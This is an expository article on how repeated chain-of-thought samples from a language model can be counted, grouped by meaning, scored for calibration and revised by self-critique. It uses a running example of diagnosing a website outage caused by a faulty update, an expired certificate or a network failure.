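# Sampling and scoring candidate explanations with a language model: chain of thought, self-critique and confidence

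## What is being sampled and what is being estimated

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It computes how probable every possible next word is, given the words so far. Separate software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Researchers ask a model the same question dozens of times, let it reason in writing each time, and treat the spread of answers as information about which one is right. The method also works on explanations of an event, and with some further arithmetic it yields a probability for each explanation, though it is easy to misread what that probability refers to.

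Suppose a website fails at midnight and visitors' browsers show a security warning. An engineer can think of three possible causes: a faulty software update broke the site, the network failed, or the site's certificate expired. A certificate is a file with an end date that proves the site's identity to browsers. Each possible cause is a candidate explanation, meaning a statement that would account for the failure and the warning if true. The engineer describes the incident to a language model and asks for the cause.

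The full procedure runs in a fixed order. The engineer first draws many chains, each a piece of step-by-step reasoning by the model that ends in an answer or an explanation, and counts how many reach each conclusion. The model may criticise and revise its chains along the way. Next, the engineer checks how far the chains agree, asks the model how confident it is, and compares its stated confidence with past results. The engineer then scores each explanation by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the evidence. Last, the engineer reweights the sample according to those scores and tests whether the result is trustworthy.

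### Drawing text from a model

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses that at each step the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Choosing the next token is a separate operation. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token is probable. The piece the dart hits determines the next token.

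A setting called temperature changes the token probabilities before sampling. The model gives each token v a raw score s(v), and the probability of v is proportional to exp(s(v)/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities are unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 100%. Deployed systems usually also remove the least probable tokens before sampling, because even a small chance of nonsense at each step adds up over hundreds of tokens.

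Sampling token by token at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, draws exactly from the model's distribution over whole texts. Any other setting draws from a different distribution, so readers need to know the temperature and the cut-off to interpret a share such as "60% of chains blamed the update".

Even the exact sample is a sample of text. Training rewards a model for matching its training text, and as Aboulalaâ points out, no term in that objective refers to the world. A high probability therefore indicates that a passage is typical of that text, not that it is correct.

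### Chains of thought and the sum over them

Early users of large models asked for the answer directly. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples before the question, each with its reasoning written out, and the models imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, so the method did not help it.

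In their control experiments, another Google model, LaMDA, solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote a chain of thought first. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. So the gain came from writing the steps first and then conditioning on them, not from extra computing time alone or from calling up relevant knowledge.

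Chain-of-thought prompting in that form is now mostly out of use, since developers train current models to reason at length before they answer. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a later theory of why the examples helped. It proves that, under its model of reasoning, the method approximates a Bayesian estimator, with one error that shrinks exponentially as the prompt gains examples and another, from pretraining, that remains. In this theory the language model infers which task the examples set, so the theory is little help in judging whether an expired certificate took down a website.

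What has survived from 2022 is the structure: the answer comes out of a chain, and the chain is random. Write x for the question, z for a chain and y for an answer. The probability that the model ends up giving y is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | z, x), with the sum over all chains z.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, call the chain a latent variable, a quantity that the sum averages over. In their setting the second factor is either 0 or 1, because the end of the chain states the answer, as in "The answer is (a)". The sum is therefore the total probability of all the chains that end in y.

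The summing matters because the most probable chain may not give the most probable answer. Suppose the model could write only four chains about the website. One, with probability 0.30, gives the certificate as the cause. Two others, with probability 0.25 each, give the update but reach it by different routes, and the last, with probability 0.20, gives the network. The most probable chain gives the certificate, but the most probable answer is the update, because its two chains add up to 0.50.

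Real models have far too many chains to list. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^470 strings of just 100 tokens. The way round this is Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces a sum too large to compute with an average over random draws. Draw N chains and take the share that ends in y:

estimate of p(y | x) = (number of chains ending in y) / N.

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses this estimator with N = 16 to track how a model's answer settles as a chain grows. Phan and colleagues interpret self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among many chains, as a Monte Carlo search for the answer y with the largest sum.

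Averaged over repeated samples, each share equals the true value p, and its typical error in a single sample of N chains is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. For a true value of 50%, that error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 chains and 5 points with 100. Small samples often miss rare explanations. One that the model gives 1% of the time is missing from 85% of samples of 16, which is a problem when the true cause is an unusual one.

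Someone also has to decide which chains reach the same explanation. "The certificate ran out" and "expired TLS credentials" are the same explanation in different words, so they are easy to merge. Hedged conclusions are harder to group, and they are common when the question is about causes. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask what to do with one such conclusion, "probably heads".

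The probabilities that the software reports for an answer cannot replace the sum over chains either. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, note that this sum differs from the probability the model gives an answer without thinking first. The probability reported after a chain gives only one term of the sum, and by then the chain has often committed to an answer.

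### Explanations and Bayes' rule

Inferring a cause from its effects is called abduction, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In Peirce's schema, roughly, when we observe a surprising fact that would be expected if A were true, we have reason to suspect A. Peirce was not consistent about whether abduction meant only thinking of A or also choosing it over its rivals. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, reports the same confusion throughout the AI literature and divides abduction into two stages, generating hypotheses and then selecting among them.

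Sampling chains of thought works well for the first stage. Counting how often each explanation appears is at best a crude form of the second, since an explanation may be frequent merely because people often write about it. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, go further and hold that language models perform only the first stage, producing candidates without validating them against reality. They grant that models do remarkably well at picking the best explanation from a given list, so their objection must be that models don't check candidates against evidence. A model that can run commands could read the certificate's end date and settle the matter, though Floridi and colleagues would attribute that check to the added system. The attribution hardly matters to the engineer, but a model without such access needs another way to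 do the second stage.

Bayes' rule supplies one. The prior is how probable an explanation was before the evidence. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. The posterior, the explanation's probability after the evidence, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Suppose the engineer's records show that updates cause 50% of the site's night-time failures, certificates 20% and the network 30%. Suppose also that the engineer puts the chance of a midnight failure with a security warning at 10% if an update was faulty, 80% if a certificate had expired and 5% if the network was at fault. All these figures are invented.

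| Candidate explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 22% |
| Expired certificate | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 71% |
| Network failure | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 7% |

The certificate is now a more likely explanation than the update, which was the favourite beforehand, because an expired certificate produces just this kind of security warning. The posterior column adds up to 100% only because the calculation leaves out every other explanation. For example, an attacker impersonating the site would also set off warnings, but that possibility gets zero just because nobody listed it.

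### Three numbers that look alike

In the toy version above, the model names the faulty update in 50% of chains, and the posterior probability that the update is the cause is 22%. A third number is how often answers like this one are right. Suppose the engineer reviews a hundred old incidents, in each of which half of the chains named the same cause, and finds that the named cause was the true one in 40 of them. Such answers were then right 40% of the time.

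Sampling more chains can make the estimate of the 50% as precise as anyone likes, but it doesn't improve the estimates of the other two figures. Estimating the 40% requires past cases with known outcomes. It describes the whole class of cases, since in any single incident the update either was the cause or was not. The 22% is calculated from the stated prior and likelihood, so it changes if either does. If the model supplied those inputs, the posterior is only as reliable as they are.

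Wagner and Abend give the clearest argument against treating the first number as either of the others. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that continues a text about the coin will reflect how people write about coins. If the model's goal is instead to predict the toss correctly, it should always say "heads", because any "tails" lowers its expected score. The frequency of "heads" doesn't have to be 60% in either case, and the reliable way to get 60% is to ask for the probability itself. Wagner and Abend conclude that when researchers read confidence off output probabilities, much of the overconfidence they report is a category error.

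Experiments in which models are told to answer randomly support the same conclusion. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and "0" otherwise. In 100 separate calls, it answered "1" twice. Raising the temperature to the maximum made essentially no difference. In a more realistic task, five models had to assign an ambiguous stretch of genetic sequence to one of two genes in proportion to earlier counts. All five calculated that the first gene should get 40% of such cases, but they almost never chose it.

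*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) reports the same result for newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was told to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, but over 1,024 calls one server received only about 0.1% of the inspections. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to be a large part of the cause. When asked for a random digit, the post-trained Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit, while its base model, trained only to predict text, put at most 14% on any digit.

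These tests asked for a random draw, which is a different request from "what broke the website?" Chains can also reach different answers because their reasoning differs, without any deliberate randomness. Still, the genetic case is similar enough to the website question to be a concern. A model could assign the certificate a 60% probability in every chain and still give it as the answer in 100 chains out of 100.

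Wagner and Abend's argument shows that frequency need not match correctness, but it does not rule out that the two sometimes match. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, base models' output probabilities match their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, and post-training makes the match worse. Researchers therefore need to measure, for each model and task, whether the share of chains that reach an answer is a good estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

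### Measuring confidence against results

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. Measuring calibration requires knowing, for each answer, a confidence between 0 and 1 and whether the answer is right. The confidence can be the share of sampled chains that reach the answer or a number written in the model's output.

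Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from answers grouped into bins by confidence. It is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right. The ECE is 30 percentage points. The six right answers contribute 0.01 each to the Brier sum and the four wrong ones 0.81 each, so the Brier score is 3.30/10 = 0.33. If the model had stated 60% for every answer, the ECE would have been zero and the Brier score 0.24. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 30-point gap. The remaining 0.24 is the lowest Brier score possible when all ten answers are given the same confidence.

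A weakness of ECE is that stating 60% every time gets a perfect score without indicating which four answers are wrong. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A coin flip gives 0.5, and so do both versions of the ten-answer case if ties count as half a win.

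If the model instead states 95% for its six right answers and 85% for its four wrong ones, AUROC rises to a perfect 1, because every right answer outranks every wrong one. The Brier score is still a poor 0.29, because the model assigns 85% confidence to answers that are all wrong. ECE is 31 points if all ten answers share a bin and 37 if each group has its own bin. This dependence on binning is a long-standing criticism of the measure.

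Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models often state confidence on a distorted scale, and because agreement among a handful of chains can take only a few values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, where people need the confidence value itself to be meaningful. The choice depends on how the confidence will be used. An engineer deciding which of fifty diagnoses to double-check needs only a ranking, but putting the model's 90% into Bayes' rule requires the scale to be right, which AUROC doesn't measure.

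Few calibration figures are published. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. Calibration is harder to measure for free-form explanations, because many wordings may be acceptable and someone has to judge each one. The website example is easier to check because the certificate has an end date that the engineer can look up.

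## Drawing the chains and counting the answers

The share of chains that blame the update depends on the temperature, the wording of the question, the number of calls and which answers are counted together. In 2022, researchers settled on a standard procedure for questions with short, definite answers. Free-text explanations need an extra step that groups them by meaning.

### From the prompt to the vote

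Researchers used to let a model write a single chain, with the most probable token at every step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced that chain with a vote. They used an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, drew 40 chains independently at a temperature above zero, extracted the final answer from each and chose the most common one. If chain i ends in answer a_i, the chosen answer is the a that maximises

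Σ 1(a_i = a), with the sum over all chains i,

where 1(a_i = a) is 1 if chain i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples gives a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. In a single chain, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two sampled chains it answered 25, once by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60 and once by placing the second stop at mile 45. Wang and colleagues reasoned that sound chains tend to reach the same, correct answer, while faulty ones tend to give different answers. With 40 chains per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Faulty chains sometimes give the same wrong answer, though, and in those cases agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

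Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain, which cut accuracy on the same problems to 59.9%. Sampling already favours probable chains, so the weight counts their probability twice. The probability of a text also shrinks with every token, so one short chain can outweigh dozens of long ones. When they corrected for length, the weights were nearly equal and accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with the plain count.

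Extracting the answer was easy in these tests because a program could take the first number after "The answer is". *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) instead passes each chain to a model at a temperature of 0.1, which returns only the final answer. An engineer who wants a diagnosis can ask for a last line that names one cause. But a chain that leaves two causes plausible must then end with one of them, so the count no longer reflects that uncertainty.

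Voting is now much less useful for raising the accuracy of strong models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 77 questions from the US law-school admission test five times each. Its five answers were identical on 97.4% of the questions, and the vote scored the same as the first answer. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports gains that level off early and sometimes reverse at high sample counts. Counting the answers is still useful for finding out which explanations a model produces and how often.

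### Choosing the temperature

Wang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. Published settings have changed little since. *PoTRE* (2026) uses 0.7 for its self-consistency runs, and *Enhancing reasoning accuracy* uses 0.8. These values seem to come more from habit than from calculation.

Choosing a sampling temperature involves a trade-off between the accuracy of single answers and the gain from voting. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) had a small Llama model judge whether pairs of questions were duplicates. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 made single answers less accurate, but increased the gain from a five-way vote from −0.06 to +2.57 percentage points. At low temperature the model tends to repeat the same answer on every call, so voting rarely changes the result. At high temperature its mistakes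 vary more from call to call, so the vote can outweigh some of them.

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) found that the best temperature changes with the number of votes, and *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that it also differs between questions. Most practitioners still use a single temperature, but spreading the samples evenly over a range can work better.

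*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) found that changing the temperature alters how much the answers vary but rarely alters which answer wins. So the temperature matters little to an engineer who only wants the winner, but a great deal to one who uses each answer's share of the count, since the shares change with the setting. Mixing temperatures makes the shares even harder to interpret, because each is then an average over several distributions. The sensible course is to fix one temperature, report it, and use the same one on the old incidents that serve as a check.

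### Grouping explanations by meaning

To count votes, an engineer must be able to tell when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but suggested that it could extend to open text given a good test of whether two answers agree. In general, that test is a function that assigns every text to a class, and the engineer counts the chains in each class.

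*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) builds such a function from entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. The question is attached to both answers before they are compared, because "Paris" on its own does not state anything. A small classifier labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neither. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if it and that member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. Measured against the researchers' hand labels for 300 answers, the classifier's accuracy was 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

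Comparing each answer with only one member per group saves time, but it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A classifier's verdicts may not follow that rule, so the groups can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Shuffling the answers and grouping them again is a useful check on whether the counts hold.

A larger language model can also do the grouping. *PoTRE* uses one as a "consensus judge" for long answers about finance. The judge, run at temperature zero, reads 16 candidates and writes out the majority answer. That is enough for a vote, but it doesn't show how many candidates gave each answer. To get each cause's share of the chains, the engineer should have the judge label each chain separately against a written list of causes, with an "other" class for chains that don't fit.

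Explanations are harder to group than trivia answers because they nest and overlap. "The certificate expired because the renewal job failed" entails "the certificate expired", but not the reverse, so a two-way entailment test puts them in different groups. A chain might also say that an update broke the renewal job and the certificate then ran out. That chain could reasonably be counted under either the update or the certificate, but the form of Bayes' rule used earlier requires explanations that exclude one another. The engineer therefore has to choose a rule before looking at the counts, such as always classing a chain by the earliest fault it names.

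### Semantic entropy

Once the answers are in groups, a single number can express how widely they spread. Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the texts s that share a meaning c, and then take the entropy over meanings:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), with the sum over all texts s in c,

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) · ln p(c | x), with the sum over all meanings c.

This semantic entropy is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it reaches its maximum of ln K if K meanings are equally common. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In their example, a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate strings, these answers have an entropy of 0.94 nats, which suggests that the model is very unsure. Merging the two Paris answers reduces the entropy to 0.33 nats.

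Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a version of semantic entropy that replaces p(c | x) with the share of sampled answers in group c, and it performed about as well. The count version also suits chains of thought better, because the probability of a final line depends on the chain before it. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten answers per question, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

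A long explanation makes several claims, and two explanations may agree on only some of them. To handle this in biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to every question. An incident report could be treated the same way, with one entropy for what failed and another for when it started.

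### Twenty chains about the website

Suppose the engineer draws twenty chains about the midnight failure. After grouping, 12 blame the update, 5 the certificate and 3 the network.

| Candidate explanation | Chains | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 12 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Expired certificate | 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Network failure | 3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The entropy is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.15 × 1.90 = 0.94 nats. The maximum for three explanations is ln 3, or 1.10, so the chains are well spread even though one explanation has a majority.

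Grouping the same 20 chains differently can change both the winning answer and the entropy. If the grouping is too fine and splits the 12 update chains into "faulty update", "bad deployment" and "broken release", with 4 each, the certificate wins with its 5 chains and the entropy rises to 1.60 nats. If the grouping is too coarse and puts the update and the certificate together as "a configuration problem", that class gets 17 of the 20 chains and the entropy drops to 0.42 nats.

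Farquhar and colleagues give a real example of the first error. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a sound answer as unreliable. Coarse groups are arguably more dangerous, because they produce false agreement, which people are unlikely to investigate. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that when it is unclear which answers are equivalent, extra votes can produce confident agreement on a wrong answer.

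The standard errors come from the formula for Monte Carlo error. For the update, the standard error is the square root of 0.60 × 0.40 / 20, or 0.11. Two standard errors either side of 0.60 gives a wide range, from 0.38 to 0.82. The update's lead over the certificate is 0.35 with a standard error of 0.19, so it is also less secure than 12 against 5 may look. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many chains.

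How many chains are enough depends on the gap between the top two answers. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that a vote picks the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of chains is at least

2 · ln(1/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over its nearest rival. For a lead of 0.35 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 49 chains. The guarantee is cautious: if the true shares were those in the table, a sample of twenty would already put the update ahead about 95% of the time. For a lead of 0.05, the formula gives about 2,400 chains. If the right answer trails, Δ is negative and no number of chains will do.

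Nobody knows in advance how far ahead the leading answer will be, so some methods decide when to stop as they draw. *Best-of-∞* (2025) uses a Bayes factor, a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses fit the data so far. This saves model calls on easy questions, but it is better suited to picking the most common answer than to estimating that answer's share. A rule that stops once the leader is far enough ahead tends to stop on a lucky run, which inflates the leader's share.

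If all twenty chains ended with the update as the cause, the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though twenty chains can easily miss a less common explanation.

More chains reduce the Monte Carlo error but not the model's bias. With 2,000 chains the standard error would be 0.01, but the update's share might settle at 0.60, still 38 points above the posterior of 22% worked out earlier. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, express the same point as a formula for the error after N independent calls:

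error(N) = Δ_ind + O(1/√N).

The first term is the fixed distance between the distribution the model draws from and the one the user wanted. The second is sampling noise, which shrinks as N grows.

Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose the certificate is the true cause and the true shares are those in the table. A single chain is right 25% of the time, but a vote over twenty chains is right at most about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect for small models on hard science problems, where extra samples only reinforce a wrong answer that is already the most common.

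### Asking for a list

Twenty calls cost twenty times as much as one. Asking for twenty diagnoses in a single response is cheaper, but counting those diagnoses does not estimate their probabilities. The model writes each entry with the earlier ones in its context and usually avoids repeating them, so a cause appears once whether its probability is 60% or 2%. The standard errors above do not apply either, because the entries are not independent draws. The martingale test is a separate check for answers generated in sequence.

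A list is useful for finding rare explanations. *PRISM* (2026) describes how repeated samples from post-trained models return to the same few familiar answers, a problem known as mode collapse, which makes rare but better answers hard to find. For example, the explanation that an attacker is impersonating the website might appear in none of twenty separate chains but still be the sixth item on a list.

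Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, prompts a model for several answers in one response, with a probability for each. Its advantage over a plain list is uncertain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the possible answers to simple questions a model covered when it could give up to 100 answers. With a plain request for all the answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% and a small Llama model 92.4%. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, they covered 77.6% and 89.3%. A variant of that prompt raised coverage to 87.2% and 93.8%, so the prompt's wording affects coverage about as much as the method does. The test did not examine the probabilities, which are more interesting to the engineer than coverage.

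### Asking for a random draw

Another shortcut is to ask the model to pick a cause at random, in proportion to its probability. The server and gene tests described earlier showed that models do this badly even when they can state the right probabilities.

In the largest test, Zhao and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 standard distributions, such as the uniform and the bell-shaped normal. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in one response and another 1,000 in separate calls, and a statistical test checked whether the numbers could plausibly have come from the right distribution. In single responses, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best for 40%. In separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed for none.

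The single responses did better because a model can balance each new number against the earlier ones, but independent samples must not depend on each other. Gu and colleagues found a worse problem in some batches from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the supposedly random digits repeated in a cycle of ten. When they made separate calls and included all the previous draws in the prompt, the model tended to jump away from the latest value.

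The same failure affects ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each and to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, most clearly separated knowing a distribution from sampling from it. They gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 coin flips generated by ordinary code and asked whether each set came from a coin with a stated bias. The model was good at this, especially at rejecting the wrong biases. They then had it generate its own flips and judge them in the same way. Its accuracy dropped sharply, except for coins that always land the same way, because its flips did not match the bias in the instructions.

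They also measured the size of the error by making 100 separate calls at each of 101 biases from 0 to 1. Llama's share of ones differed from the target by about 20 percentage points on average. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes instead of one reduced this error to 12 points, but the best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning before the answer did not consistently reduce the error.

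Decoding settings do not fix the problem either. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 10, and the samples failed the statistical tests throughout. At the extreme settings, the models also began to break the output format. The order of the options affected the samples too. Asked to choose evenly among five game moves, a model favoured "up", but when the researchers listed the same moves in a different order, it favoured "left" and "right". If the engineer's prompt lists possible causes, the software should therefore shuffle them before each call.

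### Bringing the randomness in from outside

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a method from statistics, so that a language model can carry it out in words. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Ordinary software simulates a fair coin flip and shows the model the result, along with descriptions of both coins. The model then decides whether to keep the flip. Exact rejection sampling would keep every tail and 43% of the heads. Out of 100 flips, that leaves about 50 tails and 21 heads, so about 30% of the kept flips are heads.

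This verbalized rejection sampling reduced Llama's average miss from 20 points to 6. The model still has to make a random choice about whether to keep a flip, which models are bad at, but software now supplies some of the randomness, and for one of the two outcomes the rule is always to keep the flip. When the researchers removed the software's coin and always proposed a one, the miss was about 12 points, so the prompt's wording accounts for only part of the gain.

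Other methods try to get randomness from the model itself. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and derive its choice from that. But these strings are a poor source of randomness. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 strings from each of six models and found strong preferences for certain characters in all of them. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters.

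Their own method has the model write two strings and compare them character by character, writing a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If both strings share the same bias, each is about equally likely to be higher, so most of the bias cancels. The bits form a number between 0 and 1, which the model uses to work out its draw. The method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. It still assumes that the two strings are independent, and a model that wrote the same pair in every call would get the same number each time.

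Giving the model a random number is simpler. Gu and colleagues put a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to convert it into a draw, for instance by dividing the interval into seven equal parts for seven colours. Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the test for evenly distributed digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed the test for the normal distribution. So these models can do the arithmetic but lack a source of randomness.

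Letting the model run code also works, but each run needs a different seed for its random-number generator, because the same seed gives the same numbers. In the sandbox that Gu and colleagues used, separate runs kept returning the same result until the researchers told the model to take its seed from the clock. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably, but Gemini 2.5 did not always do so.

To see how often the model reaches each explanation for the website question, the engineer can ask for the cause in twenty separate calls, without mentioning chance or using any of these devices. If the engineer wants draws in proportion to the model's own probabilities, it is better to ask the model for those probabilities and draw from them with ordinary software. The draws will follow the stated probabilities, including any errors in them.

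## Having the model criticise and revise its chains

Twelve of the engineer's twenty chains gave the faulty update as the cause, although an expired certificate fits the security warning better. The engineer could next show each chain to the model, ask what is wrong with the reasoning and let the model answer again. This is self-critique in the strict sense only if the prompt adds no outside information, such as a test result or the certificate's expiry date. Revision can repair a faulty chain, but it can also replace a sound one with a faulty one. Much of the research since 2023 is about which happens more often.

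### Forms of self-critique

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write an answer, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal, with a limit of four rounds in the paper's tests. Each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. Examples in the feedback prompt steer the model towards naming a particular passage and a particular change. For instance, "The chain never explains the security warning, so consider the certificate" would qualify.

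In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) have the model use its critique in a new attempt at the task. The model tries the task and an evaluator scores the result. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, then starts again with its latest one to three notes in the prompt. The evaluator can be another call to a model, a hand-written rule or a comparison with the correct answer. Comparing with the correct answer brings in outside feedback, which turned out to matter a great deal.

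Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, criticise their own work without a separate prompt. Partway through a chain, the model writes something like "wait, let me check that", and then confirms its result, changes it or tries another route. The engineer gets a single final answer, but the chain may contain several candidate answers.

The model can also judge whether a chain is sound without revising it, and the software then discards the chains that fail or gives them less weight. This can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, though it may discard a right one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) measured such judgements for eight models in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. On average, the models flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and passed 66.9% of right ones. If 60 of 100 chains are right, a filter with those rates keeps about 53 chains,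 of which 76% are right. That is a useful gain from a mediocre judge, but the calculation assumes that the judge errs equally often on every question. If most chains wrongly blame the update, the same model may well pass them for the same bad reasons.

### Fixing and breaking

Two rates determine what a round of revision does to accuracy. The fixing rate f is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the breaking rate b is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a share A of the answers is right before the round, the share afterwards is

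A′ = A · (1 − b) + (1 − A) · f.

Suppose that 60% of the answers are right, and that a round of critique and revision fixes 15% of the wrong ones and breaks 5% of the right ones. Of every 100 answers, 57 stay right and 6 become right, so accuracy rises to 63%. If the round instead fixes 5% of the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones, 54 stay right and 2 become right, so accuracy falls to 56%.

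Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the calculation to many rounds. If both rates stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

A(t) = L − (1 − f − b)^t · (L − A(0)), where L = f / (f + b).

| Fixing rate | Breaking rate | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 60% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
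| 5% | 10% | 60% | 56% | 45% | 33% |
| 15% | 5% | 90% | 87% | 80% | 75% |

The long-run accuracy L does not depend on the starting accuracy. Revision therefore helps only while accuracy is below L, and the same critique can improve a weak model but harm a strong one, as the last row shows. *MarkovScale* (2026) and *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) also treat answers as switching between right and wrong. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* correctly states that most answers end up right as long as the fixing rate exceeds the breaking rate, but "most" may mean only 55%, in which case revision would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 90%.

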